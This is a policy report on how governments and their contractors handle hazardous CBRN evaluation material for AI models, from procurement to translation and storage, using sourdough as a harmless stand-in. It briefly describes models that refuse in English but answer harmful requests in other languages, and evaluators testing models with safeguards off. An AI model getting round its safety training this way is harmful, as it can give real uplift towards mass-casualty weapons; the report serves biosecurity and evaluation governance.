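# Controlling Hazardous CBRN Evaluation Material When Governments Use Outside Contractors

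## What CBRN evaluation material is and who handles it outside government

A CBRN evaluation tests whether an AI model gives meaningful help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission all buy a good part of their CBRN evaluation work from consultancies, non-profit institutes and data companies.

Testing a model for dangerous knowledge requires writing some of that knowledge down. An examiner who wants to know whether a model can get a novice past a hard step needs a question about that step, a correct answer to mark against, and a record of the model's reply. Any of these could help someone who intends harm, and when a government hires contractors, copies are stored on computers it does not run. The field calls this danger an information hazard, meaning a risk of harm from the spread of true information.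 A leaked answer key is a concern because experts have checked that its answers are correct.

### What an evaluation produces

The most common kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions that every model answers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a classroom exam with marking criteria set in advance. An evaluation item is one question or task together with its answer key or scoring guide. Some items are multiple-choice, such as those in WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 chemistry questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of this benchmark in which the test program shows the model a question with four options, records the letter the model rates most likely, and counts how often that letter matches the key. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but, as the report acknowledges,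 the score does not show whether the model would help somebody in a real conversation. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticizes existing tests for checking factual recall instead of realistic misuse.

An open-ended question is closer to real use than a multiple-choice one, but it also creates more material to protect. It needs a scoring guide that describes a good answer, and the model replies in paragraphs instead of a letter. The transcript, or record of the exchange, may contain more dangerous detail than the question. Transcripts also accumulate quickly. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the US data company Scale AI announced in October 2026, has 600 questions, and Scale ran it on more than 30 models (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). That makes at least 18,000 answers, even if each model saw each question only once.

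Other tests use human participants to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a given source of help than with what they could already find. In Scale's trial, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks (tasks that could serve honest research or harm) without a model's help and about 48% with it, an uplift of about 16 percentage points. The result depends heavily on the comparison. The biological trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* tested the new model against a comparable open model and found no gain. The method is still unsettled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a draft guide to evaluating uplift out for public comment until 22 February 2027.

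Finally, red-teamers test a model by trying to get harmful output from it. Signature Science (2025), a Texas firm that sells this service, describes threat experts who play malicious actors, flag answers that would be hard to find elsewhere and correct the model's scientific mistakes. The corrected transcript is more hazardous than the raw one, which may be half wrong in ways a reader without training could not detect.

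The process also produces a threat model at the start and summary results at the end. The threat model is a written account, used by item writers, of who might misuse an AI system, what they would attempt and which steps would stop them today. The summary results are the scores, which are usually the only part the public sees.

### One item, from commission to storage

A harmless example shows how far an evaluation item travels. Suppose a government wants to know whether AI models can help a beginner rescue failing sourdough bread, and hires a contractor to find out. Here, "contractor" means the firm that holds the government's contract, and "vendor" means any outside supplier in the chain, including the contractor's own suppliers. The item's route in this example combines what contract notices and benchmark papers describe with ordinary practice, and a real item may skip a step or two.

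Officials begin with a threat model. They conclude that beginners mostly fail at fermentation and seldom at baking, so they ask for forty questions on fermentation. Up to this point, the documents are on government computers. Officials then send the specification to the contractor, whose project managers learn from it which step the government considers decisive.

The contractor finds a professional baker to write the items, either on the baker's own laptop or on an annotation platform, a website where paid specialists write and label material. The baker writes, "My loaf rose overnight in a cold kitchen and came out dense and gummy. What went wrong, and what should I change?" The answer key explains that the dough under-fermented and needs a warmer spot until it has grown by about half. The scoring guide awards one point for the cause, one for the remedy and one for explaining how to recognise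 when the dough is ready. The question alone only describes a common problem, but the key gives the remedy and the guide includes the sign that it has worked. The platform's operator may well store all three in one record.

Other experts then check each question. At least two experts from different organisations checked the WMDP-Chem questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. This is good practice, but with a private test it would also put drafts on the computers of more than one employer. Another group of experts takes the test without AI to provide a human score for comparison. They need the questions but not the answer key.

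If the government wants to know how models behave in Polish, the contractor sends the item to a translation agency, which passes it to a freelance translator and perhaps to a second who checks the translation. A translator has to read the scoring guide to translate it. The agency's software may run on another company's servers.

Next an engineer loads the items into a test program, often on rented cloud machines. A model with publicly released weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run on those same machines. If the developer offers the model only as an online service, the program sends each question to the developer's servers, which generate the answer. The developer may log both the question and the answer unless the evaluator has arranged otherwise.

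Either a human or a second AI model grades the transcript against the answer key. A grading model needs the question, answer key, scoring guide and transcript in a single prompt, so whoever hosts it receives the complete set. People still have to read the material when grading is automated. According to *SciHazard*, grading models lack specialist knowledge and rely on surface features of the wording, so an expert has to mark a sample by hand, and someone has to adjust the program until its marks agree with the expert's.

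The contractor then sends the government a table of percentages, perhaps with transcript excerpts showing what they are based on. Officials may pass a version to other agencies or to the model's developer. The last stage is storage, and everyone involved keeps something. The contractor keeps the questions to test next year's models, since scores are comparable only if the questions stay the same. The baker has a draft in an email folder, and the cloud host has backups. By now the question about bread has passed through the contractor, the baker, the reviewers' employers, a translation agency, a cloud company and one or two AI developers, and in the simplest case the government has a contract only with the contractor.

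### The European Commission's tender

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, and the office looked for contractors to help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9.08 million, split into six lots. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of the July 2025 notice, shows €9.33 million and doesn't explain the difference. SamuelK's *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025), written for prospective bidders, lists the CBRN lot at €1.8 million, about a fifth of the total.

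The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sets out much the same work for each of the five risk lots. Contractors run workshops to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They build new evaluation tools, fit existing public ones into the same framework, write a standard procedure and reporting template, and brief the office on new developments. They also do red-teaming and uplift studies on request. So for CBRN, the Commission is buying nearly every kind of material described above, including threat models.

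FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the other members. The partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. That makes six organisations over three years, not counting the experts and software suppliers they hire. Lot 6 of the tender covers software and cloud support for evaluations of all the risks, so its winner also handles the CBRN tests if they run on those systems.

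A single partner can hold a lot of this material. SecureBio (2026) lists its share as ready-made tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, new tests to fill gaps in coverage, quality checks, human baselines and the infrastructure for running it all. SecureBio also has customers outside government, and wrote in its review of 2025 that it licenses evaluations to several leading AI companies.

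The notice's only detail on protection is that the new tools are to be "private to the Commission". It does not specify how six organisations are to keep them private; the detailed terms belong in the tender documents. In a comment under the post, SamuelK also shared a chatbot's summary of the tender, according to which the rules on which countries may bid do not apply to subcontractors. This point is important, but a chatbot's summary is weak evidence for it, and only the tender documents could settle it.

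### The United Kingdom's contracts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, buys through its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In August 2024 DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids for a twelve-month contract worth £950,000. The published excerpt covers calibration of automated graders, support for human uplift studies and "compliance evaluations", which probably test whether a model goes along with harmful requests.

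Deloitte LLP, the London arm of the accounting and consulting group, beat two other bidders and signed the contract on 10 February 2025. According to DSIT's notice, *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte is to write questions or tasks and their grading rubrics, and to supply expert baselines and expert grading, with detailed guidance from AISI for each. A single supplier therefore sees the questions, the rubrics and the answers. About 9% of the work, or roughly £85,000, was likely to go to subcontractors for hands-on laboratory studies. The notice does not name the laboratory.

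AISI had been buying evaluations for a year by then. In January 2024 it gave FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation, £235,084 without a competition for "tool-enabled" biology evaluations (DSIT, 2024), so it was using an American supplier from the start. That July, Deloitte was awarded £400,000 for a suite of automated chemistry and biology benchmarks (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). In October, AISI gave Smarter Society, a London firm, a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund that sources evaluations of dangerous capabilities in general from outside suppliers (AISI, 2025). This arrangement puts an administrator between the government and whoever writes the questions.

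Neither the tender notice nor the award notice for the £950,000 contract explains how the supplier must protect what it writes. DSIT put the full requirements on its procurement portal, where bidders had free and unrestricted access to them. The only public safeguard concerns content and requires all of AISI's biological evaluation research to be based on peaceful applications of biology. Outsiders also cannot tell whether security counted in the choice of supplier, because the tender notice said that price was not the only criterion, but the award notice lists only price.

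### The United States: five suppliers and a research agreement

A centre inside NIST handles American testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which reports plans to move three of its senior officials. The newest name fits a change in official vocabulary under President Trump. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes that change at the State Department.

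NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, a solicitation from April 2025, sought outside help in assessing advanced models "on an as needed basis". The August award notice, which has the same title, lists five suppliers: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Each holds a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for later orders but is not itself a purchase. NIST then places orders as needs arise, under a $3 million ceiling, for one year with four optional extensions. SecureBio received an order worth $331,800, effective 17 October 2025, according to the contract database entry *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* from Federal Compass.

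The award notice lists no subcontractors and includes no rules for protecting the material. It is also misleading about where the material would be held. It gives the place of performance as Gaithersburg, Maryland, which is NIST's address, but Signature Science announced that it would do its work at its own sites in Austin, Texas, and Charlottesville, Virginia.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit covers "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities such as those relevant to chemical weapons, so the suppliers' material is presumably unclassified too. NIST's advertisement for a post on the centre's own chemical and biological team, by contrast, listed a clearance for Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers closely held intelligence.

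DualChem, by contrast, was built by Scale AI under a research and development agreement that the company signed with the centre in February 2025, before either renaming. Under US law, an agency may contribute staff, facilities and expertise to such an agreement but may not pay the company. The agreement was therefore not strictly a purchase, and the standard clauses of a purchase contract do not automatically apply. Government specialists helped set the scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them before inclusion.

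The questions are deliberately ambiguous: either a graduate student or someone intending harm might ask them. Models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. Sehwag also reports that models often recognised a question as dual-use but in most cases still gave a substantive answer. This may be the most important finding for anyone storing the results, because the archive consists largely of answers rather than refusals, which would be fairly harmless. The announcement does not name any subcontractors or describe where Scale keeps the questions, keys and answers or who may open them.

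Under these contracts, SecureBio works for both the US government and the EU, and separate Deloitte companies work for the US and UK governments. A breach at one such supplier could expose the tests of more than one government.

### Why governments go outside

Scarce expertise is the best-documented reason governments use outside contractors. When NIST advertised for someone to design evaluations of biological AI models, it used a fast-track hiring power reserved for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". According to a Future of Life Institute summary, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warned that EU member states are short of money and are losing technical specialists to better-paying technology companies. Zenner was referring to national regulators, not the Commission's AI Office, but both recruit from the same small pool. Laboratories are also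 scarce, and Deloitte had to look outside the firm for the wet-lab part of its British contract.

The need to test in several languages is also a plausible reason, but there is much less documentary evidence for it. The EU has 24 official languages, and a test in English alone does not show how a model behaves in the other 23. None of the notices for the Commission's tender or the £950,000 British contract lists translation among the services. If translation happens, a contractor probably arranges it through subcontracting that the public record does not cover.

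Governments also use contractors because they need tests quickly. DSIT gave FutureHouse eight weeks, from 5 February to 1 April 2024, which is barely enough time to recruit a civil servant. AISI wanted its evaluation fund to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run. Governments also need new tests as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many existing tasks no longer provide any information about what newer models can do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, the ones with a theorised link to real-world risk. A government that wants informative scores therefore has to keep ordering new items, and hard items are increasingly the ones worth ordering.

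## How to judge how dangerous a piece of evaluation material is

Some parts of an evaluation need more protection than others. Strict handling costs money, slows the work and can shut out people the test depends on, such as translators and outside reviewers. Controls should therefore match the harm a leak would do, and somebody has to estimate that harm before the material leaves the government's computers.

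### Expected harm

A simple estimate multiplies three quantities:

*expected harm = chance that the material reaches a capable, ill-intentioned reader × uplift over public sources × severity*

Uplift is the increase in that reader's chance of success, and severity is the damage a success would do. To use invented numbers, if a leaked document has a 1-in-1,000 chance of reaching such a reader, would raise their chance of success from 5% to 7%, and a success would injure 10,000 people, the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.02 × 10,000, or 0.2 injuries.

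Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, which is easy to misread. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 7% is a 1.4-fold increase, and so is raising it from 50% to 70%, but the second adds ten times as much expected harm. Uplift also depends on the reader. A specialist may learn nothing from an answer key and a complete beginner may be unable to use it, so the people to worry about are mostly in between.

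Uplift is the only one of the three quantities that researchers can measure by experiment. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write attack plans as a supervised exercise for Amazon. Some had only internet search, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some planned without the model on one day and revised with it on another. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The team counted uplift as material only if, for both new and revised plans, the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and Amazon retrained the model until it no longer provided that much. Nobody carried out a plan, so the scores are expert opinion about what would have happened.

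The same design could test an answer key by giving one group the key and the other a search engine, but that would mean giving hazardous text to hundreds of strangers. The trials described here all test access to a model instead, so they are only indirect evidence about leaked documents.

Severity has to be estimated. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a model that draws on historical cases, expert judgement and comparison with similar classes of event. These methods can probably distinguish the severity of a poisoning from that of a pandemic, but they probably can't make much finer distinctions.

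The chance that material reaches a capable, ill-intentioned reader is the hardest factor to estimate. An evaluator can count the copies, and if ten organisations each have an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%. But any estimate of how often a leak reaches somebody both able and willing to use the material is close to guesswork. The formula is therefore better for ranking documents than for forecasting casualties. Within a single test, severity and the likely readers are much the same for every document, so the ranking depends mostly on uplift and the number of copies.

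### Questions, collections and transcripts

A question can be hazardous without its answer because it shows a reader where to look. Biosecurity specialists call the danger of pointing people towards a harmful possibility an "attention hazard". The sourdough question, for example, reveals that officials think fermentation is the step where beginners fail. In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is also on the page, beside three wrong ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends blanking out details such as the name of a virus even in a single published example. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting test results, prints an example question with the pathogen and the trait under study removed.

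A collection can be more dangerous than the sum of its parts. A beginner who has a 50% chance at each of five independent steps completes the whole task about 3% of the time. An answer that makes one step certain raises this to about 6%, a gain of three percentage points. Answers that make all five certain raise it to 100%, a gain of 97 points, far more than five times the gain from one answer. No real answer key makes a step certain, but the gains compound in the same way. A full set also reveals the evaluators' priorities, including which steps they thought too easy to ask about.

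Successful transcripts may be more dangerous than either, because they can follow one user's problem through several rounds of correction until it is solved, while an answer key only states what is correct. Evaluators also have reason to switch safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues note that testing a model with its safeguards on can make it look safer than it would be once someone bypasses them. The transcripts may then contain replies that an ordinary user would not get.

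How dangerous a transcript is also depends on the skill of the person who prompted the model. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best output. A transcript by an expert red-teamer would therefore give a novice material they could not have obtained unaided. Expert ratings add to the danger. In the Amazon study, experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% (biological) to 69% (chemical) of cases, and anyone who stole the transcripts with their ratings would know which to read first.

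None of this applies to refusals. If a publicly released model freely gives the same answer, the transcript adds little to what anyone can obtain.

### Reporting tiers and risk scores

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers according to who may see it. The public tier covers the research question, general methods, the participants' background, the models tested, harmless example tasks, headline findings and the study's limitations. The trusted-network tier covers fully specified threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results. It also covers the techniques used to get the most out of a model, although many of the experts consulted wanted those published. The private tier covers specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private datasets.

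The Forum marks many of these entries as dependent on results. A harmless-looking finding moves to a more restricted tier if it exposes a weakness the developer has not fixed, and it can move back after the fix or after a set period, such as twelve months. Someone therefore has to grade the material again after the test.

The Forum's brief does not make clear where a government's contractors fit. It lists "key vendors" among the trusted networks but reserves private datasets for developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them for a decision, even though translators and annotators work on those datasets. A footnote helps by allowing some sharing of evaluation datasets through trusted networks, but the brief covers what to report rather than who may hold the originals. It has no separate entry for answer keys or transcripts.

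*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, offers a procedure for scoring information hazards. A hazard is "of concern" if somebody could misuse the information, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. The lead researcher answers ten questions when proposing a project and sixteen more within eight weeks of its start, then repeats both forms before publication. The answers yield two scores from 1 to 5, one for likelihood, on a scale adapted from US intelligence practice, and one for consequence.

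A five-by-five grid turns the two scores into one of four risk groups:

- Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction.
- Intermediate-risk work goes ahead, but the researchers publish without the hazardous details, such as methods or sensitive data. A likelihood of 3 with a consequence of 2 falls here.
- High-risk work goes ahead without public release, and only selected people with a need to know see the results.
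- Critical-risk work does not go ahead.

The repeated forms suit AI evaluations well because the most hazardous products, the transcripts, do not exist when the project begins. At RAND, the researcher does the scoring, and managers review the answers and can call in independent experts. In a government contract, the contractor would do the scoring and has a commercial interest in a low score, so the government would do better to set the grade itself.

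The grid also works worst for unlikely events with grave consequences, and most leaks of CBRN material are of this kind. Atanda and colleagues warn that likelihoods of 0.01% and 1% can share a box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For such events they recommend careful judgement and possibly calculating the expected harm directly, which again means using the formula with its uncertain inputs.

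### How WMDP became safe enough to publish

One way to reduce the problem is to write less dangerous questions. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice test. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a public test because most researchers had no access to the private ones that existed then. The original release had 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668.

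The questions test what the team described as precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. If the dangerous skill were rescuing a failed sourdough loaf, a precursor question might ask how yeast feeds, a neighbouring question might ask about a failed brioche, and a component question might ask how to judge a dough's temperature. Somebody who can answer all three probably knows a good deal about sourdough, but the test contains no instructions for rescuing a loaf.

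The team then filtered its questions, immediately removing any that a specialist flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists checked every question for sensitive information. Outside lawyers reviewed the publication against US export control rules. The work cost more than $200,000.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private set and used to test whether the proxies worked. Two language models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers applied a technique for erasing hazardous knowledge. This suggests that a public proxy can stand in for a secret test, but the evidence is thin because it covers one subject and two models that were small even then. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* likens many WMDP questions to a science quiz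 and describes the benchmark as less informative than tests of practical laboratory problems. Li and colleagues themselves warned that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence.

A government that wants to know about the working sequence still needs harder questions. Even WMDP left 122 sensitive questions that someone had to store.

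### A four-grade scale

The scale below is an illustration created for this report. It has no legal force, unlike official secrecy markings, and other people might reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. The examples use bread baking in place of a dangerous skill and assume that a government wants to prevent people from rescuing a failed loaf.

| Grade | What puts material here | Stand-in material | Who may hold it |
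|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | Anyone could find it in a few minutes | "Why does bread dough rise?", with the answer | Anyone |
| 2. Limited | It shows what the evaluators care about, but not how to do it | The question about the dense, gummy loaf, without its key; a transcript in which the model refused to help | People working on the test, under ordinary confidentiality terms |
| 3. Restricted | It gives a correct answer that is hard to find, or a plan of the whole test | The same question with its key and scoring guide; all forty questions without keys; the threat model | Named people who need that particular document |
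| 4. Closed | It would take a beginner through several hard steps | All forty questions with their keys; an expert-marked transcript that leads a beginner from a failed loaf to a good one | A few named people, on systems that the government runs or has inspected |

A document's grade depends first on uplift, and severity can then raise or lower it. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so its answer key might drop to grade 2. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, released in July 2026, has similar troubleshooting questions about pathogens of biosecurity concern, so its answer key would stay in grade 3.

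A file takes the grade of the most sensitive thing in it. A translator who receives only the question holds grade 2 material, but translators usually need the scoring guide too, which raises it to grade 3. A database that gathers every item with its key is grade 4 even if no single record is. Grades can also fall, because once public models answer a question correctly, its key reveals nothing new and the government can stop paying to protect it.

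### Does the material add anything to what is public?

Much of this effort would be wasted if a determined reader could find the same facts elsewhere. Li and colleagues judged that an unskilled person could easily find online much of what they published. Atanda and colleagues recount that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications. The programme built a basic laboratory from open literature alone but never produced a weapon. This supports sceptics of the effort in two ways, because public sources were enough to start the programme and information was apparently not enough to complete it.

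The best experimental support comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off. Nobody taught either group the laboratory techniques. Of the novices with AI, 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it, a difference well within chance.

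The trial found no significant difference between people who had an unfiltered chatbot for eight weeks and those who didn't, but this is weak evidence that a stolen list of questions and answers would make no difference either. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks put the effect at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with no benefit or a considerable one. The participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

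The participants were also novices, with four hours of training in how to use the models. The study did not test trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, or models released since. Hong and colleagues say that the result may not be appropriate as a worst-case estimate. However, the study supplied a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, so it may overstate what the novices in both groups could do outside the study.

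Results from other trials differ. Zhang found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on computer-based biology tasks, which involved no lab work. The Amazon study found no material uplift in biology. Experts who took part in work by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said uplift is hard to measure partly because of uncertain biological data and tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only by practice.

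The most useful evidence for judging leaked material comes from Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who reanalysed the laboratory trial's transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The trial's failure to find uplift from chatbots is therefore weaker evidence that a leaked answer key would be harmless, because experts have already removed the errors from the key. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so transcripts made with current models deserve a higher hazard grade than those from 2025.

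Some test writers try to write questions that cannot be answered online. According to Epoch AI, the Virology Capabilities Test was designed this way, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. An answer key to such a test is almost by definition new written knowledge. The sceptic is probably right about grade 1 material and much of grade 2, but the argument fails for hard questions with verified answers, which governments increasingly need.

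### What secrecy costs

Withholding evaluation material also does harm, because it stops outsiders from checking the test. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' reports on their models often leave out basic details of method, which prevents others from scrutinising or repeating the work. They point to the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Epoch AI gives a smaller example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, a model released in 2025. The report set a danger threshold at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%, and the report did not explain whether a score could exceed 100%. Publishing the range of possible scores would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

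Biologists have argued for years about withholding information, especially after the 2011 experiments on H5N1 bird flu. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of eleven biosecurity experts, who disagree sharply. One worries that merely acknowledging that an attack is possible can inspire an attacker, and compares this to the early 1940s, when the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. Another thinks lurid stories inspire attackers more than sober accounts of the obstacles do. A third is usually unimpressed when told the secrets, and suspects that other people's threat models contain severe mistakes that nobody can correct.

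Companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether a sequence is dangerous, but one expert in the collection complains that the government shares only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. An annotation vendor with similarly incomplete information could not tell which of its files needed the most care, so a contractor should at least pass on each file's danger grade, even where it withholds the reason.

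Eleven anonymous interviews cannot settle which side is right. One expert suggested the disagreement may mainly be about how likely malicious people are to try, and admitted to having no good numbers for this. The same lack of data makes the first quantity in the formula hard to estimate.

Most of what outsiders need is not hazardous, so there is more room for compromise than the argument suggests. McCaslin and colleagues set out 28 reporting criteria, and nearly all cover things such as the number of questions, the graders' qualifications, the human comparison group and the reasoning behind the conclusions. A developer can publish these while keeping the questions private. If a detail is itself dangerous, they recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the published report what it has seen. If the institute commissioned the test,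 a different body would need to do this.

Replication is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because a second laboratory needs the questions and answer keys to rerun a private test, not just a description of the method. For a grade 4 set, a government has to decide whether an independent check on the score is worth the risk of making another copy.

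## Translating evaluation material

Translating a test means giving it to people and companies who had no part in writing it. Little information about translation is public, so the best guides to how a government's items are handled are published multilingual tests and the ordinary practice of translation agencies.

### Why test in other languages

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) gives the main arguments for testing models in languages other than English. Not everyone who might misuse a model writes in English. Developers seldom do safety training in other languages, so a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. Some technical knowledge is also easier to find in other languages, so an English test may underestimate what a model can do.

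Measurements so far differ on whether models are less safe in languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, on 75 harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in five other languages (9.3%) were unsafe. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found that models generally produced less harmful content in Korean than in English, although the effect varied with the model and the form of the request. Their test, a joint project of Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, of which 389 concern CBRN weapons or explosives. A government therefore cannot infer from an English score whether a model will be safer or less safe in another language.

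### The route of a translated item

The first step is choosing the languages. The Forum suggests tiers, with full testing in a few priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum standard for languages with little training data. One criterion for the top tier is the presence of people who pose a risk. Every bidder would see a list chosen this way and might infer which groups worry the government. Officials can withhold their reasons and include some languages chosen only for their number of speakers.

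A person or a machine then writes the first draft. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, native Korean speakers with degrees in fields from law to science translated both the prompts and the scoring rubrics. Lee and colleagues banned them from using AI tools to write or evaluate prompts, to ensure that humans wrote the reference material. A ban that also covered translation would keep the text off AI companies' servers.

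A human translator's software can still keep a copy. Agencies commonly use translation memory, a database that stores each sentence with its translation and suggests that translation when a similar sentence comes up. If a translator works on the question about the dense, gummy loaf, the database may hold the question, the answer key and the scoring guide in both languages. It is often on the agency's or a software company's server, and deleting the translator's files does not empty it. An agency that does not keep a separate database for each client could show a sentence from the test to a translator on another job.

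Machine translation is faster, but researchers often use a model that runs on its developer's servers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus to translate 199 harmful prompts into Indian languages. The company that hosts such a model receives every prompt, and how long it keeps them depends on its terms with the customer.

Free services can be much worse. In September 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that an ordinary Google search by employees of Statoil, the state oil company, had turned up text typed into Translate.com. Slator, a trade publication, then found tax correspondence, termination letters and a bank's staff performance report the same way. Quartz's *If you value your privacy, be careful with online translation tools* reports that Translate.com had left texts open so that volunteers could improve the machine translations. It stopped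 using volunteers in 2015, but the old texts were still online two years later. NRK could still find documents three days after Statoil had asked for their removal. Translate.com also sold businesses a private service, but Statoil's employees had not used it. A contractor with a secure account may still leak an item if one freelancer pastes a difficult sentence into a free website.

Even a careful team may use an online service. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by nine public AI institutes and offices in which the Canadian team translated prompts with Microsoft's Bing Translator inside Excel "to maintain data security". This is safer than using a public website, but Excel's translation function sends the text to Microsoft, so the protection depends on the customer's agreement with the company.

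The draft next needs a reviewer who is a native speaker and knows the science. English-speaking bakers say that dough "proves" when it rises, and a fluent translator who has never baked might use the word for "demonstrates" instead. With an error like that in a question, the model under test would fail where it could have answered correctly, and the government would underestimate it. Automatic checks may miss such errors. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* used a program to score every translated prompt against the English original, and native speakers reviewed only a small sample. The average score was 0.866 out of 1, but a fluent sentence can score well with one technical term wrong. To catch that, a reviewer needs the original, the translation, the answer key and the scoring guide together, which is grade 3 material on the scale above.

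Back-translation is a further check, in which someone translates the material back into English for comparison with the original. It works best if the back-translator has not seen the original, which usually means involving another person. It also produces a second English version in different words, which a search for leaked copies using the original wording would miss.

Automated checking of translations can undo earlier precautions. The pipeline in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) used several models to produce first drafts, including two open ones that can run on a researcher's own machine. It then sent every draft to OpenAI's GPT models for back-translation, so OpenAI received the text even when an open model had translated it.

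Scoring comes last and involves the most hazardous material, the model's answers. Automated graders are less reliable in some languages than in others. Vij and colleagues found that their AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable. The judge flagged only 41 of those and no others, so a reviewer who read only the flagged answers would have missed about half of the unacceptable ones. Someone who reads the language therefore has to review a good share of the transcripts, and if the officials who commissioned the test cannot read them, someone has to translate excerpts into English.

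### How the chance of a leak grows

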